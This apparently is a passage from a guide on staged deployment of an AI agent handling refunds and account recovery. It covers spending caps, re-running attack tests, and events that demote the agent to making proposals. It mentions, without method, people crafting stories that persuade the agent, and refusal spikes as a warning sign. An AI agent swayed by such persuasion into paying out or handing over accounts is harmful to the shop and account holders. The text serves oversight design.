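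A shop that expects 100,000 refunds a month and can afford to lose £5,000 on mistaken ones needs 3,000 checks that find no mistakes to justify a limit of £50 per refund. To raise the limit to £100, it needs 6,000. This calculation covers only honest mistakes, so the shop still needs a cap on the agent's total refunds in case somebody finds a story that always persuades the agent.

Account recovery has no equivalent of a £50 limit, because an agent can't hand over a small part of an account. The deployer can begin with accounts that hold no money or private messages, but a good record there is weak evidence that the agent will handle valuable accounts well, since those attract more skilled thieves. The deployer should run the attack tests again before letting the agent recover more valuable accounts.

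The deployer should also decide in advance what will reduce the agent's authority. It could send the agent back to making proposals after a confirmed theft, a jump in refusals or a gap between groups in the paired tests, until someone has found the cause. It should also send the agent back when it installs a new version of the model or substantially changes the instructions. The first two stages are mostly automatic and might take a few days to repeat. Running the agent beside staff takes longer, so if a deployer replaces its model every two months, the agent may never get past the fourth stage.
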